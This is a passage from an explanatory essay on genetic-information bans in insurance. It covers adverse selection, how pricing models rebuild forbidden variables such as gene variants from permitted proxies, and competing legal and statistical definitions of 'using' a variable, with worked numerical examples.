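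The British code is more open, in that insurers may use a favourable result that a customer discloses. They must explain beforehand how it could affect their decision, and the code encourages applicants to consider this when shopping around. The code's example is a test that rules out a risk suggested by family history, and the government's latest review describes the practice the same way, but the wording covers any favourable predictive result. On a broad reading, about half of all customers could seek a discount for a low polygenic score. Applicants reported 2,700 predictive results to insurers in 2024, up from 1,410 in 2010, but the figures do not separate results that lowered a premium from those that insurers ignored.

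Even the family-history exception can raise prices for people who would rather not know their future. Consider 100 people who each have a parent with Huntington's disease, about half of whom will carry the mutation. Suppose 50 of them take the test and the 25 with negative results disclose them. Of the 75 who stay silent, 50 are carriers, so the share of carriers has risen from one half to two thirds. If insurers adjust their prices to match, those who chose not to be tested must pay more. But if insurers had to ignore every volunteered result, the 25 who tested negative would keep paying for a risk they do not have. Letting insurers use a good result only to cancel a family-history surcharge is a reasonable compromise because it affects few people, whereas discounts for good polygenic scores would affect nearly everyone.

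### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Selection it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory purchase | Low risks going without insurance | People must buy cover they may not want |
| Compulsory standard contract or public provision | Low risks leaving or choosing a smaller policy | Less choice, and higher taxes if the state pays |
| Subsidies linked to the price | Subsidised low risks leaving when the price rises | Taxpayers bear the rising claims |
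| Risk adjustment | Insurers drawing low risks away from rivals | Regulators need detailed data on customers' risk |
| Policy caps | High risks buying very large policies in secret | People who need large policies lose protection |
| Waiting periods | People joining only when they expect to claim soon | New customers go without full protection at first |
| Ban on using volunteered good results | Low risks leaving the common price by proving their risk | People with good results cannot correct a price based on family history |

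## How a model rebuilds a forbidden variable from permitted data

An insurer with rich permitted data may be able to price part of a forbidden variable's effect on risk without collecting the variable, although the arrangements in the previous section assume that a ban prevents this. High-risk customers then lose some of the ban's protection, but low-risk customers have less reason to leave the pool.

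### The arithmetic of a missing variable

Suppose that a customer's average claims depend on family history, which the insurer may use, and on a gene variant, which it may not:

claims = $1,000 + *a*X + *b*G

X is 1 for customers with a close relative who had the disease and 0 for everyone else. G is 1 for carriers of the variant and 0 for non-carriers. Let *a* be $500, because relatives share habits and surroundings as well as genes, and let *b* be $20,000. Family history also helps to predict who carries the variant. If 1% of customers without a family history are carriers, and 6% of customers with one, then on average

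G = 0.01 + *c*X, with *c* = 0.05

The insurer's records contain X and past claims but not G. Customers without a family history cost $1,000 + 0.01 × $20,000, or $1,200 each. Customers with one cost $1,500 + 0.06 × $20,000, or $2,700. The difference, *a* + *bc*, is $1,500. Any model that fits the records well will therefore add $1,500 for a family history, and two-thirds of that surcharge reflects the variant.

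Economists call this omitted-variable bias, but it misleads only someone who wants to know *a*. For an insurer that cannot see G, $1,500 is the correct surcharge. The claims alone produce this result, even if nobody intends it or knows that the variant exists. The insurer cannot split the $1,500 into its two parts without genetic data for at least some customers.

Family history reveals carrier status much less precisely than a test does. If insurers could use test results, carriers with a family history would pay $21,500 and non-carriers with one would pay $1,500. Under the ban, both pay $2,700. The carriers keep most of their subsidy, while the non-carriers pay $1,200 more than their own risk justifies because they have the same family history.

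A more flexible model does the same given more training data. Its prediction approaches the direct effect of the permitted data plus *b* times the best estimate of G that the permitted data allow. The model does not have to calculate that estimate as a separate step, which is one reason it is hard to define what counts as using a forbidden variable.

If either *b* or *c* is zero, the extra term disappears. In familial hypercholesterolaemia, *b* is not zero, because carriers have had high cholesterol since birth. At 35, the same reading usually means more damage in a carrier than in someone whose cholesterol rose recently, so a model that already has the reading can still improve its predictions by picking up signs of the gene. If the variant did harm only through a person's current cholesterol, *b* would be zero, and an insurer that knew the reading would gain nothing by guessing the gene.

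### Many weak clues

*Redundant encoding* means that the permitted data contain some or all of the information in the forbidden variable because they are correlated with it. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that this is why deleting a protected characteristic from a model's inputs doesn't work. They measure redundant encoding by training a second model to predict the characteristic from all the permitted data together. The second model is only guessing if it ranks a random member of the protected group above a random non-member half the time, and the permitted data reveal the characteristic completely if it does so every time.

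Testing the data together matters because weak clues can be strong in combination. Suppose ten facts are each twice as common among carriers of the hypercholesterolaemia variant as among other people, and are otherwise unrelated. The odds that a random person is a carrier are 1 to 312. Each fact doubles the odds, so someone with all ten has odds of 1,024 to 312, or a 77% chance.

Real clues overlap, so they add less than this. An insurer that already has a high cholesterol reading, for example, learns little more from a statin prescription. And few carriers would show all ten signs. But an inspector who checked the ten facts one at a time would find nothing that looked like a genetic test.

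### Why more data may not solve the problem

Prince and Schwarcz argue that reconstruction is "virtually inevitable" when the forbidden variable predicts the outcome in ways that no permitted variable captures more directly. In the equation above, this means *b* stays above zero whatever permitted variables the insurer adds. Training adjusts a model to use any correlation that reduces its errors, so the model will use whatever traces of G the data contain.

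In Prince and Schwarcz's example of a Facebook group for BRCA testing, a regulator could forbid insurers from using group membership. The BRCA variant would still predict cancer, so the model would shift to the next best proxy for it. They suggest a model without test results or family history might use television viewing, spending or location data instead. Forbidding obvious proxies works better on human underwriters, who usually need some idea of why a fact matters before they use it.

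The problem is easier to reduce when insurers can measure the real cause. Sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men. If a device in the car records sudden braking, the insurer can charge for careless driving directly, and sex becomes less useful for predicting claims. Prince and Schwarcz also imagine an employer that needs tall workers and uses a model that infers applicants' sex from their Netflix viewing. If the employer asks applicants for their height, inferring their sex no longer helps. For many inherited risks, insurers have nothing comparable to measure until the disease begins to develop, so more data will mainly help the model infer the gene.

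This argument explains why a model will be pushed toward rebuilding a forbidden variable, but it doesn't establish how well the model will succeed. Among a million customers, for example, probably fewer than 100 have Huntington's disease. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that an insurer's model could find them through visits to a support group's website. To learn that connection from claims, the model would need records of enough such visitors, and the insurer would have to wait years for them to fall ill. A language model could make the connection immediately, because its training data already included what the support group is for.

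### Race in medical images

In the best-known measurement of reconstruction, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained models to identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, which doctors cannot do by eye. The models were tested on data from other hospitals. Given a random patient of a particular race and a random patient of another, they rated the first as more likely to be of that race 91–99% of the time using X-rays, and 81% using mammograms. The researchers tested whether differences in body weight, breast density or disease explained this, but none of these predicted race nearly as well as the images did.

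A later study of heart ultrasound videos suggests that the finding does not apply to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex accurately across institutions, but predicted race less well and less consistently from one institution to another. To predict race, the models seemed to rely on other differences between the groups of patients. Such a model may still treat racial groups differently within the hospital that trained it, but it would predict race poorly elsewhere.

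*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* reports that models can also predict age, sex, smoking and blood pressure from photographs of the retina. An insurer in the EU that obtained such photographs to look for eye disease would also have a good indication of the applicant's sex, which it is not allowed to use to set prices.

### Personal traits in text

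In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked language models to infer traits such as location, income and sex from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4, the best model, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time. Some of the comments contained strong hints, so later researchers tested what a model could infer after the most explicit hints were removed.

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users directly stated personal characteristics, then asked an open language model, Llama 3.3, to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages. They scored its inferences with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing members of a group and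 wrongly including others.

| Trait | Always guessing the commonest group | Simpler statistical model | Language model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The country result may overstate what writing style reveals. The filter targeted statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, so references to local places could have remained. Many of the Brazilians could also be identified because they wrote in Portuguese. The gender result is harder to attribute to such clues, and for the typical user the model settled on the right answer after reading only 5% of the history.

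It made stereotyped mistakes, treating technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and it correctly identified only half of the women. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. An insurer that relied on such guesses would infer the forbidden variable correctly for some customers and wrongly for others, and might charge a woman a man's price because she asked about programming.

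Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, used much simpler models on more than a million Reddit comments. They converted each comment into a list of numbers and trained standard classifiers to predict the writer's traits. The average F1 score was about 0.25 higher than always guessing the most common group when predicting gender, whether the writer was American, and whether the writer was under 25. It was 0.20 to 0.23 higher for four personality traits.

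These gains are smaller than they sound. With two groups of equal size, always guessing the same one scores 0.33 on the researchers' version of the measure, and tossing a coin scores about 0.5. A gain of 0.25 over always guessing the same group would bring the score to 0.58. The researchers also concentrated on the forums and traits that had looked most promising, and some writers described themselves openly. A single comment therefore reveals little, but the ChatGPT study suggests that a long record reveals much more, as we would expect from the example of the ten clues.

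### When employers cannot ask about criminal records

People also fill in missing information. In the United States, "ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on job application forms. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after these laws took effect. Some applicants had distinctively Black names and others distinctively white ones.

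Among employers that had asked applicants about criminal records, white applicants at first received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After the employers removed the question, the gap grew to 43%. In the notation above, the criminal record is G and race is X. Employers who could no longer see G gave more weight to X, even though the law also forbids them to consider race.

Agan and Starr think the employers overestimated how many Black applicants had records, which means they used too large a value of *c*. A model trained on an insurer's own claims would tend to correct such a mistake, because overcharging a group would make its predictions worse. A language model that uses assumptions from elsewhere has no such correction unless someone tests its guesses against real outcomes. In both cases, the people most clearly harmed lack the hidden characteristic but belong to a group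 in which it is more common, or is thought to be.

### How far genes can be rebuilt

None of these studies involved inferring an inherited disease risk. Family history is the oldest way to infer one, and it is very informative for some single-gene diseases. Someone whose parent had Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation. If only a grandparent is known to have had it, the chance is 25%. But an insurer cannot use family history to determine which of two siblings inherited the mutation.

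Family history is similarly limited as a guide to a person's polygenic indexes. Even if both parents took DNA tests, their indexes would account for only about half of the variation in their children's, because each child inherits a random half of each parent's DNA. An insurer normally knows only which diseases the parents had, which is a much weaker guide.

Medical records can distinguish a sibling who carries a variant from one who doesn't if the variant has already affected the carrier's body. This is why researchers could find many carriers of the hypercholesterolaemia and sickle-cell variants from routine data. Azevedo and colleagues note that insurers can use medical records or family history to assess the risk from rare, powerful variants such as those in the BRCA genes.

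For common diseases, their figures show how much of an index's predictive power an insurer already has from non-genetic facts. The first column below gives the share of variation in disease risk that the current index explains alone, and the second gives the additional share it explains once the non-genetic facts are known.

| Disease | Index alone | Added by the index | Share of its predictive power already covered |
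|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coronary artery disease | 2.5% | 1.0 points | 60% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 7.4% | 3.6 points | 51% |
| Schizophrenia | 4.9% | 2.8 points | 43% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 7.1% | 5.3 points | 25% |
| Prostate cancer | 9.9% | 8.3 points | 16% |
| Breast cancer | 6.7% | 6.1 points | 9% |
| Colorectal cancer | 2.2% | 2.0 points | 9% |

The insurer can already charge for much of what today's index would predict about coronary artery disease while knowing almost nothing about a particular customer's score. If we treat the figures as ordinary correlations, the insurer's risk score accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the current index. For the more accurate index in the lower forecast, the share would be roughly 6%. Even a slight link can produce the 60% overlap because the insurer's non-genetic facts predict the disease far better than the index does.

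Better models might extract more from the same records. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko et al., 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model that treats a person's diagnoses as a sequence and predicts what will come next, much as a language model predicts words. The researchers trained it on data from about 400,000 UK Biobank participants and tested it on data from 1.9 million Danes. It estimates the rates of more than 1,000 diseases about as accurately as existing single-disease models. This would make it easier for an insurer to price a policy that covers many conditions. But a healthy 35-year-old has few diagnoses on which to base a prediction.

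Azevedo and colleagues doubt that non-genetic prediction will improve quickly. Doctors have used a series of formulas to predict heart disease since 1998, with major updates in 2013 and 2023, but recent comparisons found that the formulas have broadly similar accuracy. Blood tests help predict prostate cancer only after the disease process has begun. Many newer molecular measurements also reflect the body's current state better than its long-run risk. Genetic indexes, by contrast, went from explaining none of the variation in many diseases in the early 2000s to explaining 5–10%, and they can do so from birth.

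Their evidence covers only clinical and biological measurements, so purchases, searches or location data could still contribute more. But if ordinary medical records revealed most of a person's genetic risk, we would expect long-run predictions to have improved much more than they have.

Photographs of faces can reveal some genetic conditions. Gurovich and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying facial phenotypes of genetic disorders using deep learning*, trained a system called DeepGestalt on more than 17,000 such photographs. In a test on 502 images, the correct syndrome was among its first ten suggestions 91% of the time. Many of these syndromes affect development, so an adult applicant's medical records would often already include the diagnosis.

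Models can also detect mutations in tumours from microscope images. In *Classification and mutation prediction from non–small cell lung cancer histopathology images using deep learning* (Coudray et al., 2018), a model predicted six common mutations, ranking a tumour with the mutation above one without it 73–86% of the time. Such results do little to help an insurer find inherited risk in healthy people, because most tumour mutations arise during a person's life and these patients already had cancer.

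For now, insurers can best reconstruct a rare variant that runs visibly in a family or has already changed something doctors measure. They are much less able to reconstruct a polygenic index for a young, healthy customer, the case where the earlier forecasts of adverse selection were most worrying.

### What reconstruction does to the pool

Adverse selection depends on what customers know and insurers do not charge for. If customers know everything about their risk that the insurer knows, and each price equals the average risk of the customers who are charged it, then

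variation in customers' known risk = variation in prices + variation hidden from the insurer

"Variation" means variance, and prices are per dollar of cover, before costs. What customers know fixes the left side, so if reconstruction makes prices vary more, the hidden part must shrink by the same amount. Reconstruction therefore reduces the scope for adverse selection exactly as much as it undoes pooling.

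In the earlier market, where the sharp predictor separates customers with a 5% risk from those with a 95% risk, the low-risk customers leave if everyone is charged the same price. Suppose the insurer has a model that flags ten of every 100 customers, including six of the ten high-risk customers and four low-risk ones. The average risk is 59% in the flagged group and 9% in the other. The total variance in risk is 0.0729. Charging each group a price based on its average risk reflects 0.0225 of that variance and leaves 0.0504 hidden within the groups, so the model has undone about 31% of the pooling.

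That is enough to keep most of the pool insured. The 90 customers without a flag pay 7.2 and keep 92.8, and the low risks among them stay because going uninsured is worth only 92.3. The four high risks in this group also stay and pay the same price. In the flagged group, the four low risks go uninsured rather than pay 47.2, and the price for the six high risks then rises to 76. If the model had caught only five of the ten high risks with the same number of flags, the price for unflagged customers would have been 8, the low risks would have left, and the flag would have helped nobody.

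Equal changes in variance can therefore have very different effects on customers. The example assumes that insurers sell only full cover. If they could sell smaller policies, one of them might still draw away the low-risk customers. Even so, the example shows that a ban insurers partly evade can work better than one they obey completely.

Farinha Luz, Gottardi and Moreira (2021), in *Risk Classification in Insurance Markets with Risk and Preference Heterogeneity*, examine when better information for insurers helps customers. They cite simulations by Handel and colleagues (2015) in which letting insurers price on full health information increased cover, but the harm from uncertain future premiums outweighed that gain. In their own model, customers can buy any amount of cover and differ in both risk and risk aversion. Customers already largely sort themselves by how much they buy, so there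 is less risk pooling for better information to undo.

They find that giving insurers a signal about risk makes every type of customer better off on average if and only if the signal separates people more clearly the further apart their risks are. For a simple flag, the chance of being flagged must either consistently rise or consistently fall as risk increases. The benefit is an average over the flag's possible outcomes, so a low-risk customer who is unlucky enough to be flagged can still end up worse off.

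A proxy can fail this condition. Suppose that carriers of a moderately dangerous variant often join a patients' group, while carriers of a more dangerous one rarely learn that they have it. A model that uses group membership would flag carriers of the moderately dangerous variant more often than carriers of the more dangerous one. Using membership might improve the insurer's predictions overall and still leave some types of customer worse off.

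### When the insurer knows more than the customer

The division of risk assumes that customers know at least as much as the insurer, but a customer who has never taken a test may know less. Customers cannot base their insurance choices on a risk they are unaware of. If an insurer infers that risk and charges for it, customers share less risk with no reduction in adverse selection.

The same flag can therefore help in one case and harm in the other. If nobody knows their own type, all 100 customers will pay 11.2, and the pool works without the flag. With the flag, ten of them must pay 47.2 and the rest pay 7.2. The table compares what each arrangement is worth to people before they know their type or whether the model will flag them.

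| What customers know | No reconstruction | Insurer uses the flag |
|---|---:|---:|
| Their own risk | 80.6 | 85.5 |
| Only the average risk | 88.8 | 87.7 |

The case for letting insurers reconstruct genetic risk gets stronger as more customers take genetic tests and learn their own results.

*Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) studies another advantage that an insurer may gain from large amounts of data. In the model, customers know their own habits but not whether they have a physical vulnerability. The insurer knows neither fact about an individual, but it alone knows how the two are related in the population.

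For example, suppose everyone has an expected loss of at least 10. Careless habits add 10 and the hidden vulnerability adds 30. Half of customers are careless, and half are vulnerable. If the two traits are unrelated, careful people should expect to lose 25 and careless people 35. But if two-thirds of careful people are vulnerable and only one-third of careless people are, both groups should expect to lose 30. Careful customers who think they are good risks are then mistaken, and knowing their own habits doesn't help them choose insurance.

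A monopoly insurer earns most when customers' private knowledge is useless in this way, because it no longer has to offer some of them better terms to get them to reveal their type. It therefore wants customers to believe they are in this situation. But customers can learn from the policies on offer, so an insurer that tailors its policies too closely to the true relationship reveals what it knows. Brunnermeier and colleagues find that the insurer's best strategy is to hide the relationship over one range of possibilities and reveal it fully over the rest.

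The insurer earns more if customers believe whatever it tells them. It then persuades low-risk people that they are in danger and sells them generous cover at a high price, while high-risk people buy too little. This reverses ordinary adverse selection. An investigator could look for it by checking whether an insurer's customers with the most cover make fewer claims than its other customers.

These results depend on a single insurer that can commit in advance to what it will reveal. When Brunnermeier and colleagues add competitors that lack the data, both customers and the market as a whole gain. Forcing the insurer to publish its statistics also helps customers, but it reduces the total benefit from insurance because customers who understand their risk better can again use that knowledge to choose their coverage.

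## What it means for a decision to use a forbidden variable

An insurer could charge more to members of a Facebook group for BRCA testing without seeing any test results. Its prices would still partly reflect what those results would show. Whether this breaks a ban on using genetic information depends on what counts as use, and a regulator needs a definition exact enough to test whether a pricing model complies.

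### Knowing a fact and acting on it

Suppose a juror hears a confession that the judge then rules inadmissible. The ruling is a reason not to convict because of the confession, even though it does not make the juror forget the confession or think it less likely to be true. The philosopher Joseph Raz called this an *exclusionary reason*, a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

A genetic ban can work the same way. An underwriter who learns that an applicant carries a BRCA variant has an ordinary business reason to charge more, and the ban requires the underwriter to disregard that reason. A £1,000 fine for charging more would instead let the insurer weigh that reason against the penalty, so it would ignore mild variants but still charge for dangerous ones, whose carriers most need the protection. An exclusionary reason applies to every case within its scope, however strong the excluded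 reason is. A Huntington's result on a British life policy above £500,000 is outside the scope of the code, so the insurer may weigh it like any other fact.

An insurer can therefore know a fact and still comply with the ban. It may not charge an applicant more because they probably carry the variant, whether the evidence is a laboratory report or membership in a Facebook group. The same evidence may also support a permitted reason. For example, an insurer may charge more for high cholesterol because it damages arteries, but not because it suggests a genetic disorder.

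Unlike an underwriter, a pricing formula has no reasons that a regulator can ask about. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) suggest that automated systems should instead "simulate ignorance" of protected information. A system does this if it never infers the information, or if the inference does not affect its decision. We still need a way to tell whether an inference has affected a decision.

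### Inputs and correlations

Under the narrowest definition, a model uses a variable only if the variable is one of its inputs and changing it can change the output. An inspector can check this without reading the model, by altering the entry for a test result and seeing whether the price changes. The insurer in the BRCA example passes because its model has no entry for test results, and so would any model that only reconstructs the forbidden variable from other inputs.

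Under a much broader definition, based only on the output, a price uses genetic information if it is correlated with carrying the variant. The surcharge for group members then counts as using genetic information, because members are more likely to be carriers. But it also counts as using race, even though membership is probably useful to the insurer for reasons other than race. Almost any accurate price would count as using information about some gene, since genes affect weight, blood pressure and much else that insurers may ask about.

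The correlation test can also miss deliberate evasion. Datta and colleagues imagine a shop that targets pregnant customers with advertisements for baby products, and hides this by also showing the advertisements to people who are not pregnant but seldom look at advertisements. An insurer could do something similar with prices. Suppose half of group members and half of non-members intend to buy, the rest are only comparing prices, and the insurer can tell them apart. It quotes a high price to members who intend to buy and to non-members who do not. Half of the people in each group get the high quote, so the quotes are unrelated to membership, but everyone who pays the high price is a member.

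### Whether a permitted variable still predicts claims

Under the earlier test from Prince and Schwarcz, group membership is a proxy if it stops predicting claims once the model includes each customer's genetic risk. This test fits the idea of an excluded reason better than correlation does, because it separates what membership reveals about genes from anything else it reveals. The test can also show that a variable is only partly a proxy. In the earlier family-history example, the surcharge would fall from $1,500 to $500, the part that does not depend on the variant.

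The inspector needs genetic data, however, and a model with thousands of inputs can spread a proxy over many of them. Prince and Schwarcz note that some models use more than 70,000 variables. They suggest that regulators ask for a plausible causal explanation of only the variables a model relies on most. For example, an insurer could explain that baggy eyes might predict an early death because they can be a sign of too little sleep, but it would struggle to explain why a hairstyle might predict one.

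They go too far when they add that a variable with a causal link to the outcome cannot act as a proxy. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, give diabetes as a counterexample. Diabetes raises medical costs directly, but it is also more common in some ethnic groups, so a model's surcharge for diabetes may be based partly on what the disease reveals about ethnicity. A good causal explanation justifies some surcharge, but the right amount may be smaller than the model's.

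### Causal paths

UC Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than men because women applied to more competitive departments. Once researchers took the choice of department into account, women were slightly more likely than men to get in. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) use this case in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* to argue that we need to know how a forbidden variable affects a decision. They draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. One path in the Berkeley case ran from sex to department to admission, and the dispute was about whether that path was acceptable.

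"Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning" offers two definitions. The stricter one treats every path from the forbidden variable to the decision as discrimination unless it passes through a *resolving variable*, one whose influence we have decided to accept. The more lenient one accepts every path unless it passes through a variable we have labelled a proxy. Under the strict definition, a charge for high cholesterol is acceptable only if the law accepts cholesterol as a resolving variable. The causal graph shows exactly where such a choice is needed, but we have to make it ourselves.

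The BRCA group shows a gap in both definitions. If a woman joins after receiving her own test result, a causal path runs from her variant to her membership and then to her price. But if she joins because her mother had cancer, her own variant did not cause her to join. Her mother's variant caused the cancer, and she may have inherited that variant, so her membership still predicts her risk. A ban based on causal paths would therefore have to cover variants in the applicant's family as well as the applicant's own.

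Kilbertus and colleagues also give a test that starts from the proxy. Let P be the proxy and R the model's output. The model passes if, for any two values *p* and *p*′ of the proxy,

P(R | do(P = *p*)) = P(R | do(P = *p*′))

Here "do" means setting the proxy directly, regardless of what would normally determine it. In the BRCA example, the range of prices must be the same whether we make everyone join the group or keep everyone out.

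Deleting the proxy from the model may not be enough to pass. Suppose joining the group leads people to attend three more screening appointments a year, and the insurer adds $20 to its price for each appointment. Members would still pay $60 more after the insurer stopped recording membership. To remove this difference, the insurer has to keep membership in the model and subtract its effect, so that this part of the price is $20 × (appointments − 3) for members and $20 × appointments for everyone else.

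Estimating the 3 appointments that joining causes is difficult. If members attend five more appointments than other people on average, two of those may be due to worry about family history, which would have taken them to the doctor even if they hadn't joined. An insurer that subtracted all five would give people a $40 discount for joining.

More data may not settle such questions. Kilbertus and colleagues present two causal graphs, based on earlier scenarios from Hardt, Price and Srebro, that can produce exactly the same data, so no statistical test can distinguish them. In one graph, the forbidden variable affects the best prediction only through an accepted variable, while in the other, some of its influence bypasses that variable. An insurer and a regulator could therefore agree on all the data and still disagree about whether a price is legal.

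A person's habits cannot change the genetic variants they inherited, so we can rule out causal graphs with arrows from habits to those variants. But nobody has a reliable causal graph of the thousands of facts in a person's shopping or browsing history.

### Steps inside the model

Datta and colleagues don't need such a graph because they look for cause and effect inside the program that calculates the output. They split the program into an intermediate step and the rest, which takes the step's result as an input. The program has *proxy use* of the forbidden variable if the result of some step tracks that variable and affects the output.

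Few steps track a variable perfectly, so the definition has a threshold for each condition. Let S be the result of the step and G the forbidden variable. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H(S | G) is the uncertainty that remains about S when we know G. The *association* between them is

1 − [H(S | G) + H(G | S)] / H(S, G)

The association is 0 if S and G are unrelated and 1 if each completely determines the other. The *influence* of the step is the probability that the output changes when we replace one random person's result for that step with another random person's. Proxy use occurs if the association is at least ε and the influence is at least δ. Whoever applies the definition chooses both thresholds.

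The definition requires S and G to predict each other because, with enough data about customers, a model can predict almost any forbidden variable from all its inputs together. If predicting G were enough, nearly every model would count as using a forbidden variable. Requiring G to predict S as well picks out the part of the data that carries the forbidden information. If only the last digit of a postcode reveals race, then a step that uses the last digit is a proxy, but the whole postcode is not.

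Suppose that 10 of 3,000 applicants carry a BRCA variant and 20 belong to the group, including 5 of the carriers. The association between membership and the variant is then 0.11. If members always pay more, the influence is the probability that one of two random applicants is a member and the other is not, which is about 1.3%. Datta and colleagues set both thresholds at 0.1 in one of their tests. That test would miss the surcharge because the group is so small that its influence falls below the threshold.

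A regulator enforcing a genetic ban would therefore need a much lower threshold for influence than for association. The influence measure also counts a £1 price change the same as a £10,000 one, so it needs adapting before it can measure how serious a violation is.

The definition does cover the insurer that hides its surcharge by quoting high prices to people who will not buy, because the program contains a step that checks for membership, and changing the result of that step changes the quote. The inspector has to read the code to find that step.

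Datta and colleagues prove that a satisfactory definition of using a variable cannot rest on inputs and outputs alone. Suppose half of customers have some trait, and let Z be 1 for those who have it and 0 for the rest. Let X be an unrelated coin toss, also recorded as 1 or 0, and let Y be 1 if X and Z differ and 0 if they match. A program that reads Y and Z and reports whether they differ uses Z. But its answer always equals X, so another program could give identical answers by reading only the coin toss. Whether a model uses Z therefore depends on how the calculation is written. This is awkward for a law meant to protect customers, who care about the price they are charged rather than how the code computes it.

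### Finding and repairing proxy use

The search calculates the association and influence of every expression in the program and reports the expressions that reach both thresholds. In a decision tree, which sorts people using a series of yes-or-no questions, the expressions are mostly questions and branches. In a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, the search must consider every combination of terms, so each extra term roughly doubles the work.

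A person then decides which of the reported steps are unacceptable. For each of these, the repair procedure searches in or near the step for code it can replace with a constant, and chooses the replacement that reduces accuracy the least. It repeats this until no unacceptable step remains. This always ends, because every replacement makes the program smaller.

Datta and colleagues tried this on four datasets. The first covered about 48,000 American adults, and the task was to predict income without relying on marital status. They withheld marital status, but the model used a variable recording family relationships as a close substitute. When they removed that variable and retrained the model, it combined age, sex and capital losses into a new proxy. Prince and Schwarcz expect this kind of substitution when a regulator bans obvious proxies one at a time. The repair removed the new proxy and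 left most of the decision tree unchanged.

The other cases depended more on human judgement:

| Dataset | What the model predicted | Proxy found | Researchers' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of women in Indonesia, 1987 | Use of contraception | Low education, for religion | Possibly unacceptable |
| About 700 school records from Portugal | Poor grades | Little time spent studying, for alcohol use | Acceptable, because study time clearly affects grades |
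| About 10,000 American families | Interest in credit | Number of children and income, in a test concerned with health | Income acceptable, number of children possibly not |

In another test, the researchers hid a complete model of alcohol use at random places inside the model of grades. The search found it every time. The repair changed the predictions more when the hidden model had more influence on them. These tests show that a search can find a proxy nobody thought to look for, though none of them involved genetic data or insurance.

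The method assumes that the company holding the data will hand over the program, a representative set of customer records and the value of the forbidden variable for those customers, and that it will not try to evade the search. A dishonest insurer could split one strong proxy into many weak ones, each below the thresholds, and the search would miss them because it does not add them up. Ordinary training can have the same effect by accident, as when a model draws on ten weak clues about a gene.

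Large neural networks are a further problem, because writing one out in this form would produce an impractically large program. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, by Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, extends the approach to models that predict a number instead of a category, which suits insurance prices better. So far, the method is better suited to the simple models that actuaries have long used than to the models most capable of reconstructing a forbidden variable.

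If nobody has collected the forbidden variable, the auditor may have to infer it. Datta and colleagues defend this by arguing that the auditor uses the inference for a different purpose. The idea of an exclusionary reason supports their argument, since the ban excludes the variable as a reason for charging more and doesn't apply to checking whether somebody charged more for that reason.

The definitions give different answers about cholesterol as well as the BRCA group:

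| Definition of use | Surcharge for group members | Same charge for high cholesterol, whatever its cause |
|---|---|---|
| The variable is an input | Not use | Not use |
| The output correlates with it | Use | Use |
| A permitted variable predicts less once the model includes it | Use | Use, but only for the part of the charge that reflects the gene's extra risk |
| It affects the output along a disallowed path | Use, if the law labels membership a proxy | Not use, if the law accepts cholesterol |
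| A step tracks it and changes the output | Use, if the influence threshold is low enough | Probably not use, because most high readings have other causes |

Only the third definition can divide a single surcharge into a permitted part and a forbidden part. That makes it the most useful for setting prices, because the insurer can keep the permitted part and remove the rest.

### A price that averages out the forbidden variable

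Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to do this that keeps more accuracy than banning every suspicious variable. The insurer first trains its model with the forbidden variable included, so that the model doesn't use the permitted variables as proxies for it. The insurer then sets prices as if every customer had the population average of the forbidden variable.

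Lindholm and colleagues later derived essentially the same price from formal definitions of direct and indirect discrimination. According to *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026), they were the first to define these mathematically. Let X be the permitted data about a customer. A price that simply ignores the forbidden variable G equals

cost without G × P(no G | X) + cost with G × P(G | X)

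where P(G | X) is the share of people with the same X who have G. The corrected price uses the share in the whole population instead:

cost without G × P(no G) + cost with G × P(G)

Suppose one customer in five has G, which adds 200 to a base claim of 100. A quarter of customers belong to group A, where half have G. The rest belong to group B, where one in ten has it. Members of group A also cost 30 more for a legitimate reason unrelated to G.

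| | Cost without G | Cost with G | Share with G | Ordinary price | Corrected price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A | 130 | 330 | 50% | 230 | 170 |
| Group B | 100 | 300 | 10% | 120 | 140 |

The ordinary price for group A is 0.5 × 130 + 0.5 × 330, or 230, and the corrected price is 0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 330, or 170. The gap between the groups falls from 110 to 30, so 80 of the original gap was due to the proxy effect. In the notation of the earlier family-history example, the correction removes *bc* and keeps *a*.

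To set the ordinary price, the insurer treats membership in group A as evidence about G and raises the estimated chance from 20% to 50%. To set the corrected price, the insurer uses 20% for everyone, as if group membership revealed nothing about G. The corrected price follows an exclusionary reason, because the insurer may know that half of group A has G but does not act on it.

If belonging to the BRCA group affects claims only through its link to the variant, the surcharge for members disappears. An applicant with familial hypercholesterolaemia would still pay for high cholesterol, but only for the average harm of cholesterol at that level, with nothing added for the gene it may indicate.

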